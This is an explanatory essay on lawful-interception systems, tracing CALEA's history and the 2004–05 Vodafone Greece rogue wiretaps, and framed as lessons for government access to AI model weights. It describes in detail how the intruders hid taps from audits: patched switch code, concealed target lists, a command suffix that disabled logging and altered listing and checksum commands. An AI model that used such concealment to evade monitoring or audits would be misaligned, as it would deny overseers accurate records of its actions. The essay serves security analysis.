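# Lawful interception systems exploited by intruders, and what the cases imply for government access to AI model weights

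## How interception was built into telephone networks, 1992–2003

Lawful interception is the collection of a person's communications by a telephone or internet carrier for an authority with legal authorisation, usually a court order. Many countries require carriers to build their networks so that they can do this on request. The result is a mandated access path, a technical route into a system that exists because a law or an agreement requires it. In telephone networks this is normally also a standing path, which stays installed and ready whether or not anyone currently has authority to use it. Intruders have used such systems for their own purposes, most clearly at Vodafone Greece in 2004–05 and in the breaches of US carriers that became public in 2024. Governments are now seeking or gaining access to facilities that hold the most capable AI models. How much of the telephone experience applies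 there depends on whether an intruder could also use a path built for a government, and whether engineers can build one that an intruder could not use.

Those facilities have to protect a set of files. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. A thief copies the weights, so the owner keeps the original and may notice nothing. The thief can then make more copies and run the model without contacting the owner's machines again, so the owner has no account to close or key to revoke. A carrier that finds a rogue wiretap can shut it off, and although the intruder keeps what he has already heard, he hears nothing more. By contrast, a single completed transfer of weights gives the thief the whole model for as long as any copy exists.

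### One tap, step by step

A tap begins on the requesting side, with the police or intelligence agency that asks for the data and later receives them on its own computers and through its own accounts. In a US criminal case, the agency applies to a judge. According to *Security, Wiretapping, and the Internet* (Landau, 2005), an article by a computer scientist then at Sun Microsystems, the judge must find probable cause that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit an indictable offence, and that the tap will catch communications about it. The judge must also find that ordinary investigation has failed, or looks too dangerous or unlikely to succeed, and that the line plays a part in the crime. For foreign intelligence, a separate court decides whether there is probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The requirements are looser for pen register and trap-and-trace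 data, which show whom a target contacts and who contacts the target, but not the content. An intruder on the requesting side can read the applications and learn of taps before they start. With a stolen official account, the intruder might also be able to send a carrier a request that looks genuine.

The order then goes to the carrier, where an employee checks it and sets up the tap. Someone who deceives or recruits that employee can get a tap without an order. This was once the main way to gain unauthorized access. According to Landau (2024), in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*, automation has since removed most people from the process, and breaking into a system is easier than finding and recruiting an insider.

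The employee works with the administration function, the part of an interception system where staff enter, change and end authorised taps. It holds the target list, which records who is being intercepted, for whom and under which order. Before the 1990s, US telephone companies kept such records in databases at their "work centers", of which each city had a few. Landau's 2024 article describes the modern arrangement as more centralised, though designs vary by carrier. Mobile networks keep part of this information in the home location register, the carrier's database of subscribers. When a subscriber roams, the visited carrier consults that register, learns of the court order and starts the interception itself.

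Someone who can only read the target list cannot hear calls, but the list may still be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the calls. It shows which of the service's agents the other government has found and, by omission, which it has not. Someone who can also write to the administration function can add, redirect or end a tap. If they end one, the police stop hearing the suspect and may assume the silence is a fault.

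The administration function sends instructions to the intercept function, the part of the switch or router that copies communications. In a computerised switch, a call is a table entry that connects an incoming line to an outgoing one. The intercept function sends a copy of the stream to another destination. An intruder who controls the intercept function directly can get the content of any call that crosses the switch. He may also be able to bypass the administration function, so that the target list looks normal to the carrier's staff. The intruders at Vodafone Greece bypassed it in this way in Ericsson's switch software.

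The carrier then delivers the intercepted material to the agency over two channels, one for the signalling (numbers dialled, call begun, call ended) and one for the content. Carriers at first used leased lines, which are comparatively easy to secure, but US rules later allowed delivery over the internet. Small and medium carriers often use an intermediary company to handle delivery to the various agencies. An intruder on the delivery path cannot choose targets but collects whatever the police are collecting, and at an intermediary may collect it from several carriers at once. Landau also reports that J-STD-025A, a version of the US industry standard for switches with built-in interception, did not require authentication for access to either channel.

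The logs are the last component. The switch, the administration function and the delivery equipment can each record what they did and when. These records make possible a reconciliation audit, which compares the taps that are running with the taps that were authorised. The audit depends on the two lists being independent, because they will match if both come from a machine that the intruder controls. An intruder who can erase log entries can hide his taps from the audit, and can also hide from the victims how long he was there and whose calls he intercepted.

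### Why the FBI wanted a mandate

For most of the twentieth century, the police needed no law about network design, because an officer with a warrant could attach alligator clips, or the equivalent, to a suspect's line at the local exchange. Even the law requiring telephone companies to help with taps came late. *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the House Judiciary Committee's report on that year's bill, describes how a telephone company refused to assist with an authorised tap and a federal appeals court sided with the company in 1970. Two months later, Congress provided that judges could order carriers to give all necessary technical assistance. No court ever ruled on whether a company also had to design its network so that a tap would work.

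After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, law enforcement had to negotiate with many carriers instead of one. The FBI counted two thousand common carriers in 1994 (Landau 2006, *National Security on the Line*). Digital switches also brought services that defeated taps clipped to a phone line. With call forwarding, the switch redirects the call before it reaches the suspect's line, so a tap on that line picks up nothing. A mobile phone has no line of its own to clip. ISDN, an early digital service, carried several streams of voice and data at once over a single connection.

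In 1992 the FBI proposed Digital Telephony, which would have built wiretapping standards into the design of digital switching equipment. It covered every provider of electronic communications, a group the House committee later described as every business and institution in the country, and early versions would have barred any service that the police could not tap. Industry and civil-liberties groups opposed it, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. There was also little evidence that the FBI needed it. Landau's 2005 article recounts a *Washington Post* report in which FBI officials said they had not yet fumbled a criminal case because they could not place a wiretap. When a public-interest group sued for the record of impeded cases, the FBI released a four-page list with all the information blacked out.

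In 1994 the FBI reported that an informal survey of federal, state and local agencies had found 91 cases in which technology had kept them from fully carrying out authorised surveillance. When people continued to doubt the problem, the FBI asked the agencies again and raised the total to 183. The House committee published a breakdown. The largest item, at 54 cases, was a shortage of ports on cellular systems, which limited how many taps a carrier could run at once. In another 33 cases, the agencies could not capture dialled digits at the same time as the audio. Speed dialling, voice dialling and call waiting accounted for 20, voice mail for 12 and call forwarding for 10. According to a report on the August 1994 hearing posted to the Interesting People mailing list, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, conceded under questioning that many of the 183 cases involved pen registers and not wiretaps.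 The public never saw the details. When the survey was released late that year, after the law had passed, only the column headings and the types of crime under investigation were readable.

The committee had better evidence than the FBI's tally of 183 cases. In 1992, analysts from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, had interviewed telephone companies and switch makers. They concluded that call forwarding, fibre and ISDN did cause problems for wiretaps, but also that the FBI had not adequately defined what it needed. Roy Neel, president of the telephone companies' association and the industry's main spokesman on the bill, was asked whether much of the ability to wiretap would soon be lost. He answered that for a number of new services, "that is probably true." His answer carries weight because the telephone companies expected to bear the burden of the bill. It is fair to conclude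 that some taps were failing and that more would fail, but nobody outside the government could judge how many investigations had suffered as a result.

The bill that passed was narrower than the 1992 proposal and covered only common carriers. It dropped a clause that would have made telephone companies decrypt encrypted conversations whether or not they had the key, gave records of electronic communications more protection, and authorised $500 million to pay for changes to existing equipment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, supported the final version while others continued to oppose it, and its support helped persuade the telephone companies. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning also backed the bill, circulating an essay, *Support the Digital Telephony Bill!* (1994), which argued that changes in technology threatened court-ordered taps. Freeh called passage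 that year a "drop-dead issue", according to EFF's (1994) summary of a September hearing. The bill became law on 25 October as the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (U.S. Congress, 1994), known as CALEA.

### What CALEA required

CALEA gives nobody permission to wiretap. That authority comes from other statutes. It tells carriers what their equipment must be able to do once an order arrives, and the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* set out four things:

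1. Isolate a subscriber's communications quickly and let the government intercept them, to the exclusion of everyone else's.
2. Isolate call-identifying information, such as the numbers at each end of a call, and let the government have it in a form that it can match to the call. Under a mere pen register order this may not include the subscriber's physical location, beyond what the telephone number gives away.
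3. Deliver both in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do all this unobtrusively, and in a way that protects the communications that nobody has authority to intercept as well as the information about the government's own interceptions.

The third item requires the carrier to deliver intercepted communications remotely, except in emergencies, when monitoring may take place on the carrier's premises. The fourth legally requires the carrier to keep the target list secret, and it is in the same section that requires the carrier to be able to tap.

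The act also bars law enforcement agencies from using it to demand a specific design or prohibit a new service. It exempts private networks and "information services", which in 1994 meant the internet. A carrier need not decrypt communications, or ensure that the government can, unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. A carrier that supplies encryption but keeps no key must therefore still give the government access to the communications, but need not make them readable.

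The security clause, 47 U.S.C. 1004 (*Systems security and integrity*), sets two conditions for any interception on the premises where a carrier houses its switches. The carrier must ensure that the interception can start only with both "a court order or other lawful authorization" and the "affirmative intervention" of one of its own officers or employees. That person must follow rules set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator.

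Congress broadened the clause before enacting it. The House committee's draft said that a court-ordered or lawfully authorised interception could start only with an employee's intervention, which on its face covered police taps but not taps by anyone else. The enacted text covers *any* interception, so carriers must also keep unauthorised taps from starting. The change had little effect for the next three decades. The FCC's rule, *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021 edition), requires each carrier to appoint a senior officer responsible for the clause and to make sure that staff have both legal and company authorisation before they act. These controls apply to employees, so they don't stop an intruder who never deals with one. In 2025 the FCC first read the clause as a duty to secure the network as a whole, a reading summarised by the National Law Review.

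A safe harbour provision also shaped what carriers built. A carrier that follows a publicly available industry standard for interception counts as meeting the four capability requirements, and the FCC may write a standard if the industry has not written an adequate one. This gave companies certainty but left the security of the equipment largely dependent on what the standard contained. The safe harbour does not cover the separate security clause. A carrier could therefore follow J-STD-025A fully, with no authentication on the delivery channels, and still have a duty to prevent unauthorised taps, though the standard contained no instructions for doing so.

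### What people believed about security

The House committee presented the employee requirement as a privacy protection, writing that it would prevent the police from activating interceptions remotely or on their own inside a carrier's premises. Congress was concerned about misuse by the government, and had reason to be. From the Truman years to the Nixon presidency, the FBI had wiretapped Supreme Court justices, congressional staff and others without warrants. Requiring an employee to see an order is a sensible defence against an overeager agent, but it does very little to stop someone who breaks into the computer the employee uses.

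Freeh assured Congress that fears of increased vulnerability were "unfounded and misplaced". The quotation is second-hand, from a letter that Senator Ron Wyden sent to the Justice Department and the FCC in 2024 and that Techdirt's *Wyden* quotes at length. Wyden writes that security experts had warned at the hearings that the new systems would be prime targets for hackers and foreign intelligence services. The three quoted words don't show which warnings Freeh was answering or how much thought he had given them.

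The best-known warning was about the network breaking down. David Farber, a professor of telecommunications who had helped design the first electronic switching system at Bell Labs, testified to a House subcommittee on 3 May 1994. In *Hearing on Communications and Computer Surveillance, Privacy and Security* (1994), he objected that Digital Telephony would force manufacturers to redesign some of the most complex software in existence, in three years, on a network he already considered only marginally reliable. He pointed to the bugs in much simpler programs such as DOS and saw "opportunities for chaos". He reported industry cost estimates of $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year and thought them low. Landau's 2024 article cites this testimony as a warning about security risks. It can be read that way because complex software has flaws that let intruders in, but Farber did not make that connection,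 and his section on Digital Telephony does not mention intruders.

Farber came closer to the problem in another part of the same testimony, on Clipper, a government plan for encrypted telephones whose keys approved organisations would hold in escrow. He sketched an alternative in which a judge would issue a cryptographically signed electronic warrant naming the device and the period. Each key-holding organisation would check the warrant before releasing its part of the key, and the decryption box would check the warrant's validity and dates again before it would work. The machine would therefore verify authorisation each time, with a record that auditors could inspect, whereas CALEA relied on an employee reading a court order.

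Others did raise security itself. Jerry Berman of the EFF argued at the September 1994 hearing that the government should reimburse the industry, because companies left to pay for everything might accept solutions that "short-cut the privacy and security of telecommunications networks". He was predicting that carriers, which earn nothing from wiretap systems, would buy the cheapest that complied if they had to pay for them. In 1997 the EFF and two other civil-liberties groups objected to going ahead with CALEA before the industry had settled its security procedures, but CALEA went ahead anyway.

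By the late 1990s, outsiders had already reached both of the things CALEA would connect, the records of taps and the switches that carry calls. Before CALEA, the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into the wiretap databases of the telephone company PacBell, which were then still scattered among local work centers. In 1997 a teenager reached a NYNEX telephone switch in Massachusetts from the internet. The switch required no authentication because its builders had assumed that only authorised people would connect to it. The teenager corrupted its data and cut off the control tower and main radio transmitter at Worcester's airport for six hours. Neither case involved a CALEA system, but anyone assessing the new law's risks at the time could have known that such intrusions were possible.

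A few years later, internet engineers turned down the same request. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, stated in a May 2000 policy, RFC 2804, that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing them. It took no position on whether wiretapping is right. It argued partly on technical grounds, much as Farber had, that a tapping feature makes a protocol more complicated, which tends to make it less secure. The policy kept interception out of the common standards, but equipment makers could still add the feature to their own products, and governments could still require it.

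### Cost and uptake

Carriers were supposed to comply by October 1998. The industry published its interim standard, J-STD-025, only in December 1997, and the FBI, which had expected more, asked the FCC to add nine further capabilities, known as the punch list. The FCC granted six in August 1999. An appeals court sent four of them back to the FCC a year later, and in April 2002 the FCC reaffirmed all six and gave carriers until the end of June to comply. Capacity was also in dispute. The FBI first asked for networks that could run 30,000 interceptions at once, when the annual total was less than a quarter of that. After protests over its method, it produced a new estimate of 60,000. The main disputes of those years were about how much the police would receive and who would pay for it, and they hardly touched on whether anyone else could get at the same data.

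*The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the FBI had spent over $450 million in ten years. About $400 million bought software licences in bulk from manufacturers such as Nortel, Lucent, Motorola and Siemens, so that carriers could install the interception software without charge. Another $50 million bought licences for an added feature. The FBI estimated that the software was activated on 10 to 20 percent of wireline switches, about half of the wireless switches that predated 1995, and 90 percent of the newer wireless ones.

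As the inspector general said, these percentages are rough estimates. The FBI had inferred them from which carriers asked for extensions, assuming that those who stopped asking had complied. No rule required carriers to report, and the FCC did not even know how many carriers there were. Five wireline companies that the auditors interviewed reported much higher compliance, with 1,624 of their 4,135 older switches and all 1,285 of the newer ones compliant, a little over half of the total. Most of the companies with noncompliant older switches said they were waiting for the FBI's money to activate the software. So a decade after the law passed, the government could not say with confidence which of the country's switches had a working interception function, and it had no list of those an intruder might exploit.

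CALEA's requirements spread abroad before they were extended to the internet. The FBI pressed other governments to adopt similar laws, and manufacturers had to meet American requirements anyway if they wanted to sell in the United States. The European interception standard followed CALEA's model, and switch makers sold equipment designed to meet it to carriers across Europe, including Vodafone's Greek subsidiary. In August 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband access and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Bellovin, Blaze and Landau (2005) promptly attacked the decision in *The Real National-Security Needs for VoIP*, but an appeals court later upheld it by two votes to one.

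## The Vodafone Greece wiretaps, 2004–05

From August 2004 to March 2005, intruders used the interception software inside Vodafone Greece's switches to tap the mobile phones of about a hundred people, including the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis. No court had ordered the taps. The intruders sent copies of the calls to prepaid mobile phones in central Athens. Vodafone found out only because one of the intruders' updates went wrong.

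The main technical account is *The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007). They read technical documentation and hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, obtained through a freedom of information request, and interviewed people connected with the case. Their description of the intruders' code relies on what Ericsson and the official investigators said, and in a few places they say they are guessing.

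The targets included Karamanlis's wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, Greece's European commissioner and senior staff of the navy and several ministries. They also included journalists, peace activists, members of civil rights groups and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the total at 106. Nobody has found any recordings, so nobody outside the operation knows how many of the calls the intruders listened to. The intruders had fourteen phones to receive the copied calls, so if each phone took one call at a time, they could follow at most fourteen conversations at once.

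### An interception function without its controls

Vodafone ran its network on Ericsson's AXE switches, and Ericsson had divided interception between two products. The intercept function was the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES), the software in the switch that copies tapped calls to a police line. The administration function was the interception management system (IMS), which Ericsson sold as an option. In a network with both, an employee who receives a court order fills in a form in IMS, and RES then carries out the tap. IMS keeps a list of the taps that staff have requested, and RES keeps a list of the taps that are running.

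Vodafone had RES but not IMS. According to Prevelakis and Spinellis, RES came with release R9.1, a general software upgrade that Vodafone's technicians installed in early 2003. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens*, a 2015 investigation by James Bamford, dates Ericsson's delivery of the upgrade to 31 January 2002. Either one date is wrong or about a year passed between delivery and installation.

Vodafone and Ericsson disagreed about whether Vodafone knew it had received the feature. Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2006) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report with both accounts. Vodafone said that Ericsson had never told its top managers in Greece about the feature or given the technical division a special briefing. Bill Zikou, the head of Ericsson in Greece, testified that his company had informed Vodafone through its sales force and instruction manuals. Ericsson's letter accompanying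 the upgrade did mention RES, which supports Zikou's account. But both statements could be true, because a line in a letter or manual may never reach anyone who would ask whether an intruder could use the feature.

Vodafone had little reason to buy the other half. It would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the extra hardware, software and passwords, and Greece had no legal procedure for taps of this kind. *Neos Kosmos*, a Greek-Australian newspaper, published the findings of *Kathimerini*, the Athens daily that worked with The Intercept. It reports that in December 2003, under heavy US pressure before the Olympics, the public order ministry called in the country's three mobile operators to discuss lawful interception. A general election the following March delayed the presidential decree the plan needed. The decree took effect only on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone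 ordered its technicians to remove the rogue software. Vodafone ordered Ericsson's full interception product after that.

Throughout the period of the taps, Vodafone's switches therefore contained the means to tap customers' calls, but Vodafone had no legal procedure for using it. Vodafone lacked IMS, the part of the system with the safeguards, which kept a record of each request and provided the form normally used to start a tap.

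### What the intruders installed

A telephone switch has to run for years without a restart, because a restart disconnects calls and leaves people unable to reach the emergency services. Ericsson therefore let technicians change the AXE's programs while they were running. The release that Vodafone used in 2004 had about 1,760 blocks of code, each with a small space called a correction area. To patch a block, a technician replaces one instruction with a jump to the correction area and puts the new instructions there, so the program runs them instead.

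The intruders used this maintenance feature to patch 29 blocks. The patches let the switch's central processor start a tap through RES without IMS. For each call to or from a chosen number, the switch set up the same kind of connection as in a lawful tap, but sent the copy to one of the fourteen prepaid phones, which investigators called shadow phones. It also sent those phones text messages with the location and other details of the call. Ericsson's engineers later estimated that the whole program was equivalent to 6,500 lines of code.

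Much of the intruders' work went into hiding the taps. A normal tap would have put the target's number into an official registry in the switch. The intruders kept their numbers in two areas of the rogue software's memory that the rest of the switch had no record of. A list of active blocks should have shown technicians that interception blocks were running without reason, but the intruders had apparently altered the listing commands to leave those blocks out. Before an upgrade, technicians also check that the existing code is intact by comparing checksums, short values calculated from the contents of each block. The blocks passed as unaltered. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had changed the command that prints the checksums, but they could not confirm it.

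The intruders also needed a way back in to change the list of targets. ADAE, the Greek communications-privacy watchdog, found that they had altered the part of the switch that reads administrators' commands. An ordinary command followed by six spaces turned off the transaction log and the alarm that would have reported that the log was off. The switch then accepted interception commands without recording them. The intruders also added their own user name and password. Programs that change a system and hide the change are called rootkits, and Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier one on a special-purpose machine such as a telephone switch.

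The mobile network encrypted only the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station. Calls crossed Vodafone's core network unencrypted, so an intruder in the switch could hear them. End-to-end encryption would have prevented this, and would also have made lawful taps very difficult.

How much the intruders depended on RES is less clear. They could rewrite a switch's code while it ran, so they might have been able to write their own routine for copying calls. RES gave them one that Ericsson had already built for that equipment. No public evidence shows whether they would have managed without it, which limits how much blame can be placed on the interception feature rather than on the switch's poor security.

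The preparations began two months before the Olympics, which opened on 13 August 2004. The first two shadow phone accounts date from 6 June, three more from 9 June and the last nine from 4 August. Between 4 and 10 August the intruders installed their software in three exchanges, and from 9 to 11 August they loaded the numbers to tap. According to The Intercept, ADAE's report says someone removed part of the software on 28 September, just after the Paralympics, and new software went in less than a week later. At the end of October the intruders added a fourth exchange, but did not use it to monitor anyone.

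### The failed update

A fault at that fourth exchange led to the discovery of the intrusion. On the evening of 24 January 2005, someone updated the rogue software there and set up two test numbers for interception. The update interfered with forwarding text messages from another mobile operator. Hundreds of messages went undelivered, customers complained, and the switch generated an automatic failure report. The errors stopped the next day, but Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause.

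Ericsson's engineers began with the memory dumps. An AXE switch regularly saves a complete copy of its programs and data, mainly so that technicians can restore it after a fault. The engineers found two areas in these copies that contained telephone numbers, and then the programs that used them. The programs were in machine code, so the engineers reconstructed an approximation of the original source code and ran it in a simulated switch to see what it did. Once they knew where the software kept its numbers, they checked the same places in older dumps and learned the dates of the taps, the full list of targets, and who had called whom, when and for how long.

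The work took five weeks. On 4 March Ericsson told Vodafone that there was unauthorised software in two of its exchanges. Vodafone had unknowingly destroyed the rogue code at another exchange on 11 February, when it upgraded that exchange to the next software release. Vodafone's technicians isolated the remaining code on 7 March. The next day Giorgos Koronias, the chief executive of Vodafone Greece, ordered them to remove it.

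### What an audit would have caught

IMS and RES each keep a list, so a carrier that has both can run a reconciliation audit. Suppose the carrier has court orders for three numbers, 101, 102 and 103. The table shows what the audit would report in five situations.

| Situation | Authorised list (IMS) | Registry in the switch (RES) | Calls the switch really copies | Audit result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
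| Everything is in order | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102, 103 | Lists match |
| An insider starts a tap in the switch, without an order | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102, 103, 207 | 101, 102, 103, 207 | 207 has no order |
| Someone secretly ends a lawful tap | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102 | 101, 102 | 103 is not running |
| Someone enters a false order | 101, 102, 103, 207 | 101, 102, 103, 207 | 101, 102, 103, 207 | Lists match |
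| Rogue software taps 207 and keeps it out of the registry | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102, 103 | 101, 102, 103, 207 | Lists match |

The audit does not cover the fourth column. Call the authorised list *A*, the registry *R* and the taps actually running *T*. The carrier wants to know which taps are in *T* but not in *A*. The audit finds those in *R* but not in *A*, which gives the right answer only if *R* and *T* are the same. If an intruder can start a tap without making an entry in *R*, that condition fails and the audit finds nothing wrong. The false order defeats the audit differently, by putting a false entry in *A*. To catch it, the carrier would have to check *A* against the courts' own records.

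The audit would have found nothing at Vodafone, though it should have been unusually easy there. The company was running no lawful taps on these switches, so *A* was empty and any number in the registry would have proved there was an intruder. But the rogue software kept all of the intruders' numbers in its own memory, so the registry would have been empty too. According to The Intercept, the missing IMS gave the operation the opening it needed, because without IMS there was no audit trail. That probably overstates the difference IMS would have made. If Vodafone had bought it, the rogue software would still have bypassed it, and a comparison of the two lists would still have found nothing. Buying IMS might have helped less directly, by making Vodafone's staff aware that their switches could intercept calls.

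The dumps revealed the taps because they contained everything in the switch's memory, including the areas that the registry left out. Ericsson's engineers also read the dumps on another computer, where the intruders' changes to the switch's commands had no effect. A technician at the live switch had to use those altered commands to see what it was running.

This check also had two weaknesses. The switch wrote its own dumps, so a more thorough intruder might have altered what went into them. Prevelakis and Spinellis therefore recommend a separate monitoring computer with its own software, so that nothing in the switch can change the logs or dumps. The other weakness was that nobody looked at the dumps in the months before January, when Vodafone already had the means to find the numbers. Engineers opened dumps after a fault, and the taps had not yet caused one.

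Prevelakis and Spinellis also suggest looking for the taps in ordinary call records. Each tapped call produced a second connection to a shadow phone, so a statistical analysis might have shown that a few prepaid phones kept receiving calls whenever certain officials were on the phone. Telephone companies already ran such analyses for marketing. This check looks for the effects of *T* directly, so it does not depend on the registry. It would fail against an intruder who could edit the call records or who sent the copies out by a route that left no such records.

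### Lost evidence and the fines

The dumps showed what the software had done, but not who had installed it. To find out, investigators needed records of who had logged in to the switches and who had entered the buildings, but almost all of those records were lost.

The exchanges' transaction logs might have recorded the installation in August, but Vodafone kept them for only five days because storage was short and billing data took priority. Engineers reached the exchange management system through three access servers, which also kept logs. In July 2005, during the investigation, Vodafone upgraded two of these servers and wiped their logs. It had kept no backups, although company policy required them. Tamper-evident logs would not have helped, because Vodafone itself deleted the records.

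The visitor books may have been the worst loss of evidence. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge, so the sign-in book could have provided a name. Vodafone kept such books for six months, and in July 2005 it destroyed the one that covered January. There should have been a second record, because the exchange stood on the campus of Intracom, a Greek technology company, and visitors had to pass Intracom's gate. But Intracom's books did not record visits to the exchange by its own employees.

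When Vodafone removed the software on 8 March, investigators lost their chance to catch the intruders at work. Had the taps kept running, the police could have monitored the shadow phones and located them by triangulation. Ioannis Korantis, the head of Greece's intelligence service, told parliament that with the shutdown "the string broke" that could have led to the culprits. Koronias said that he had acted to protect his customers' privacy and that the company had to react immediately. The choice was difficult, because leaving the software in place would have let an unknown party keep listening to the prime minister. But Vodafone could have asked the police or ADAE to decide, and it asked neither. Koronias told the prime minister's office on 10 March, two days after the removal.

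Most accounts say that the removal warned the intruders. Prevelakis and Spinellis's timeline raises a doubt about this, because the shadow phones made no further calls from 4 March, the day Ericsson told Vodafone and four days before the removal order. If the intruders had already stopped by then, someone may have tipped them off. The evidence for this is thin, because the phones rarely made calls anyway and the timeline does not give the date when they stopped receiving copies.

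The authorities also handled the evidence poorly. The police could have impounded the equipment, but they interviewed employees and relied on what Vodafone gave them, apparently because they feared disrupting the mobile network. The government kept its inquiry secret for eleven months before telling the public on 2 February 2006. By then the access logs and the visitor book were gone.

On 14 December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million. The Independent reports that the fine was for failing to protect the network adequately. EDRi, a European digital rights group, reports that ADAE also blamed the company for obstructing its investigation and failing to report the surveillance software. Vodafone called the decision groundless and said it would go to the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court. *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal* reports that the company also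 called the investigation incomplete because it had not taken Ericsson into account. ADAE replied that its inquiry would continue and that it had asked Ericsson to testify. In October 2007, Belic reported in *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping* that the telecoms regulator had fined the company a further €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules.

Prevelakis and Spinellis thought that punishing the operator was a mistake. They argued that a carrier makes a convenient scapegoat when the culprits are unlikely to be found, and that punishing it teaches other carriers to keep quiet about intrusions. They would have preferred a system like the one for aviation safety, where outside agencies closely monitor manufacturers and airlines to prevent accidents. Their objection is fair when a carrier is fined for being hacked, but weaker when it is fined for failing to report the hack, because without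 that fine carriers would have even less reason to come forward.

### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

Costas Tsalikidis, 38, managed network planning at Vodafone Greece. His mother found him dead in his apartment on 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the removal and the day before the government learned of the taps. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) sets out the facts and the later inquiries.

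He had worked close to the affected system. He was responsible for accepting new software from Ericsson on Vodafone's behalf, and he met Ericsson's representatives every month. On 31 January, a week after the failed update, he had offered his resignation, but he then agreed to stay on for a time. His fiancée testified that about a month before his death he had told her that leaving Vodafone was a matter of life and death, and that the company faced a problem that threatened its existence. This evidence does not establish whether he had discovered the taps, had helped someone to install them or had no part in the affair.

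The first coroner concluded that he had died by hanging. In June 2006 a prosecutor closed the case, having found no sign of a crime, although the order described the death as causally linked to the wiretapping. His family did not accept that he had killed himself. In 2012 they presented reports from two forensic experts who criticised the original autopsy, and the authorities reopened the investigation and exhumed the body. Toxicologists found no poison or drugs, but warned that too much time had passed to rule them out. A laboratory found a broken neck bone but could not determine whether it broke before or after death. Two of the three coroners now gave the cause of death as unclarified. In 2014 a prosecutor closed the case again, citing the new reports without discussing their contents.

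The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously on 16 November 2017 that Greece had violated the right to life by failing to investigate Tsalikidis's death effectively, according to its press release, *Inadequate investigation into the death of a phone operator employee* (2017). The judges considered the evidence inconclusive, with suicide "only one of the possible explanations", and faulted the prosecutor for not explaining the contradictions or ordering further tests. They thought the authorities had all the more reason to be thorough because a prosecutor had already linked the death to the wiretapping. The ruling covers only the second investigation, since the family had complained too late about the first, and it does not establish how Tsalikidis died.

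Days later, an appeals prosecutor in Athens asked for the file to consider reopening the case, according to Statewatch's *Greece* (2017). A prosecutor later found that the death was murder, according to headlines in a source list compiled by the podcast Darknet Diaries. That finding is not a court verdict, and it does not settle what Tsalikidis knew about the taps.

### Who was responsible

The skill needed to write the code is only limited evidence of who wrote it. Few people anywhere could program an AXE switch, but many of them lived in Athens, because Intracom had done a large part of Ericsson's AXE development under contract for fifteen years. In a sidebar to Prevelakis and Spinellis's article, Steven Cherry and Harry Goldstein describe a theory that Intracom had a commercial motive to spy on the new government, which controlled the company's biggest customer. They don't endorse the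 theory, and the only evidence they offer for it is the company's skills and the location of the exchange.

Investigators have also disagreed about whether an insider helped. ADAE concluded in 2006 that help from inside Vodafone had been "absolutely necessary" at certain stages. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but found no conclusive evidence of one and considered a remote intrusion possible.

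The telephone records point more clearly to the US embassy. At a press conference in February 2006, ministers said that the shadow phones had connected through four antennas in central Athens. Those antennas covered the embassy and much of the city centre. ADAE later found a closer connection, but accounts of it differ. Neos Kosmos reports that at least one of the shadow handsets had been used with a SIM card registered to the embassy, while The Intercept reports that a shadow phone's SIM card had been used in a handset registered to the embassy. Investigators traced more than 40 calls to and from the embassy, including its main number, the Marine guard and the FBI office. This is the best public evidence of American involvement, because someone trying to frame the embassy could have placed the shadow phones nearby but would have had much more trouble obtaining one of its phones or SIM cards.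 The records do not show who made the calls or who wrote the software.

In February 2015 the Greek magistrate Dimitris Foukas issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, a retired CIA officer who had served at the embassy, on charges of espionage and violating communications privacy. The case against him rested largely on four of the shadow phones, which came from a shop in Piraeus. According to Neos Kosmos, the shop's manager testified that Basil's wife had bought them, and the prosecution argued that she had done so on his behalf. The Intercept, which obtained the prosecutor's report, quotes the manager as saying only that she was "known" to the shop. Her family had long owned a home a few miles away, so its staff might have known her even if she hadn't bought the phones.

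Basil's relatives say he would never have spied on Greece. He at first offered through a lawyer to answer questions, but dropped the offer after his name reached the press. He did not respond to The Intercept, and the CIA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) declined to comment. Prosecutors completed their report in June 2015, and a judicial council then had to decide whether to proceed.

The most detailed account comes from an unnamed former senior US intelligence official, quoted by The Intercept, who claims to have been involved in the operation. According to the official, the NSA installed the taps with the Greek government's knowledge and approval, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics, and promised to turn them off afterward. It did, but it left the software in place and later turned it back on to spy on Greek officials. The official also said that neither the US ambassador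 nor the CIA's station chief in Athens had approved this, and that the station chief learned of it only when the Greeks called him.

Some of the evidence fits. ADAE documented the removal on 28 September and the reinstallation within a week, which match an operation that someone ended and then resumed. NSA documents from the archive of Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, show that the agency planned to send its largest Olympic team yet and to support the Greek intelligence service. According to one, its hacking unit had carried out operations "against Greek communications providers". An NSA presentation from 2012 covers how to exploit other countries' lawful interception systems and lists ways to recognise data from companies that build them, including Ericsson. So the agency had the presence, the skills and, at least by 2012, an established interest in this kind of target.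 But none of the passages that The Intercept quotes about Athens mentions Vodafone, RES or taps on Greek ministers.

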